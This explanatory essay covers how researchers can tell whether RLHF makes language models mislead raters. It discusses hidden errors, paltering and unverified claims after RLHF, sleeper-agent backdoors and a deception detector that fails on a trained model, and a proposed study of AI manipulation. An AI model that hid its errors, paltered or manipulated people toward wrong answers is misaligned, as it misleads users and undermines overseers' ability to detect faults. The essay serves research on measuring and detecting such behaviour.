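This example shows that a style can help a wrong answer in two ways. It can make the answer more appealing, which lowers the correct answer's style advantage d in the choice model, or it can hide the error, which lowers b, the effect of correctness. The table uses the earlier invented values (b = 0.8 and g = 1) and covers the cases where training makes the wrong answers one point more appealing, reduces b to 0.2, or does both. The independent correct answer has the model's style from before training.

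| Effect of training on wrong answers | False positive rate | Win rate, minimal-edit pairs | Win rate, independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 69% | 69% |
| More appealing | Rises | 69% | 45% |
| Errors better hidden | Rises | 55% | 55% |
| Both | Rises | 55% | 31% |

The false positive rate rises in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. Minimal-edit pairs cancel a style's appeal but not how well it hides errors, because an obscure program stays obscure after repair. A researcher could therefore repair wrong answers from before and after training and compare how often the repaired versions win. If they win less often after training, the trained model's errors have become harder to see. If the win rate falls only on independent pairs, the trained model's wrong answers have become more attractive. The four-answer design measures both effects for a single model, so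 running it on each version would show which effect had changed.

### Deception and honest error

These win rates don't show that a model deceived anyone. Deceiving someone usually means trying to make them believe something you think is false. A model that gives a wrong answer as its best attempt has made an honest error, however confident it sounds. With both repaired and independent pairs, raters react to the text, so the same wrong answer produces the same win rate whether or not the model had any sign that it was wrong.

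Wen and colleagues' term for the effect, "unintended sophistry", can obscure this. "Unintended" means that the developers didn't set out to train a misleading model. It leaves open what, if anything, the model was aiming at.

The shortened passages make deception less likely in the reading task. If the answers that raters saw came from the same shortened texts as in training, the model usually could not know which option was right. It could still invent a quotation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes such cases as a disregard for truth, and they resemble neither a lie about a known fact nor an honest mistake. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to above 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which is misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

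Researchers who want evidence about the model itself have to look beyond raters. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that Anthropic had built for *sleeper agents*, models deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The detector compares the model's internal activity when the answer to whether it is a helpful AI is yes with its activity when the answer is no, and uses the difference to score new answers. On sleeper agents, it separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly (99.3%, where guessing gives 50%). On their own model, Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and tried many settings, but their best result was little better than guessing.

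They conclude that a detector that works on deliberately deceptive models may not work on a model that became misleading through training. But the detector could have failed because it missed an internal sign that the model's programs were wrong, or because the model had no such sign.

A simpler test is to ask the model the same question without asking it to argue for an answer or win a rater's approval. If it usually answers correctly when asked this way but defends the wrong answer to raters, honest error becomes less likely. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, honest error is the simplest explanation.

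### Arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one

Researchers can also decide in advance which side the model takes. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) proposes giving people a decision that has a right answer but is too hard to make unaided, for instance because there are too many documents to read in time. Some people would get help from an AI that argues for the right answer with good reasoning, and others from an AI that argues for a wrong one. Both AIs would use the same underlying model, to isolate the effect of persuasion. The study would compare how often each group decides correctly and how suspicious people become, since a more aggressive persuader may be more influential but also easier to catch.

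The proposal by Levy and colleagues is close to an independent same-model pair in which each rater sees only one of the answers. Its main comparison is between an AI that is right and honest and one that is wrong and manipulative, so it changes two things at once. They therefore suggest a third group whose AI argues for the right answer with bad reasons. A fourth group, whose AI argues honestly for the wrong answer, would complete the design, but it isn't in their proposal.

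| | Honest argument | Manipulative argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Proposed baseline | Proposed additional group |
| **Wrong answer** | An honest mistake | Proposed main test |

With all four groups, a researcher could test whether people accept a wrong answer more often when the AI is trying to mislead them than when it is mistaken. If the two rates were equal, the attempt to mislead would have had no effect beyond that of the error. A fifth group working without an AI would show whether a gap between the groups comes from good advice helping or bad advice hurting.

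Levy and colleagues have so far tested their setup only with language models in place of people. Their design also has a weakness that Wen and colleagues criticised in earlier work. The researcher tells the model to mislead, and people may respond differently to a model that learned to do so in training. The study could include both a model trained like Wen and colleagues', which would answer without instructions, and a copy without that training, which would be told to argue persuasively for the same wrong options. Comparing how often people accept each model's answers would show whether training alone can make a model as misleading as direct instructions do.
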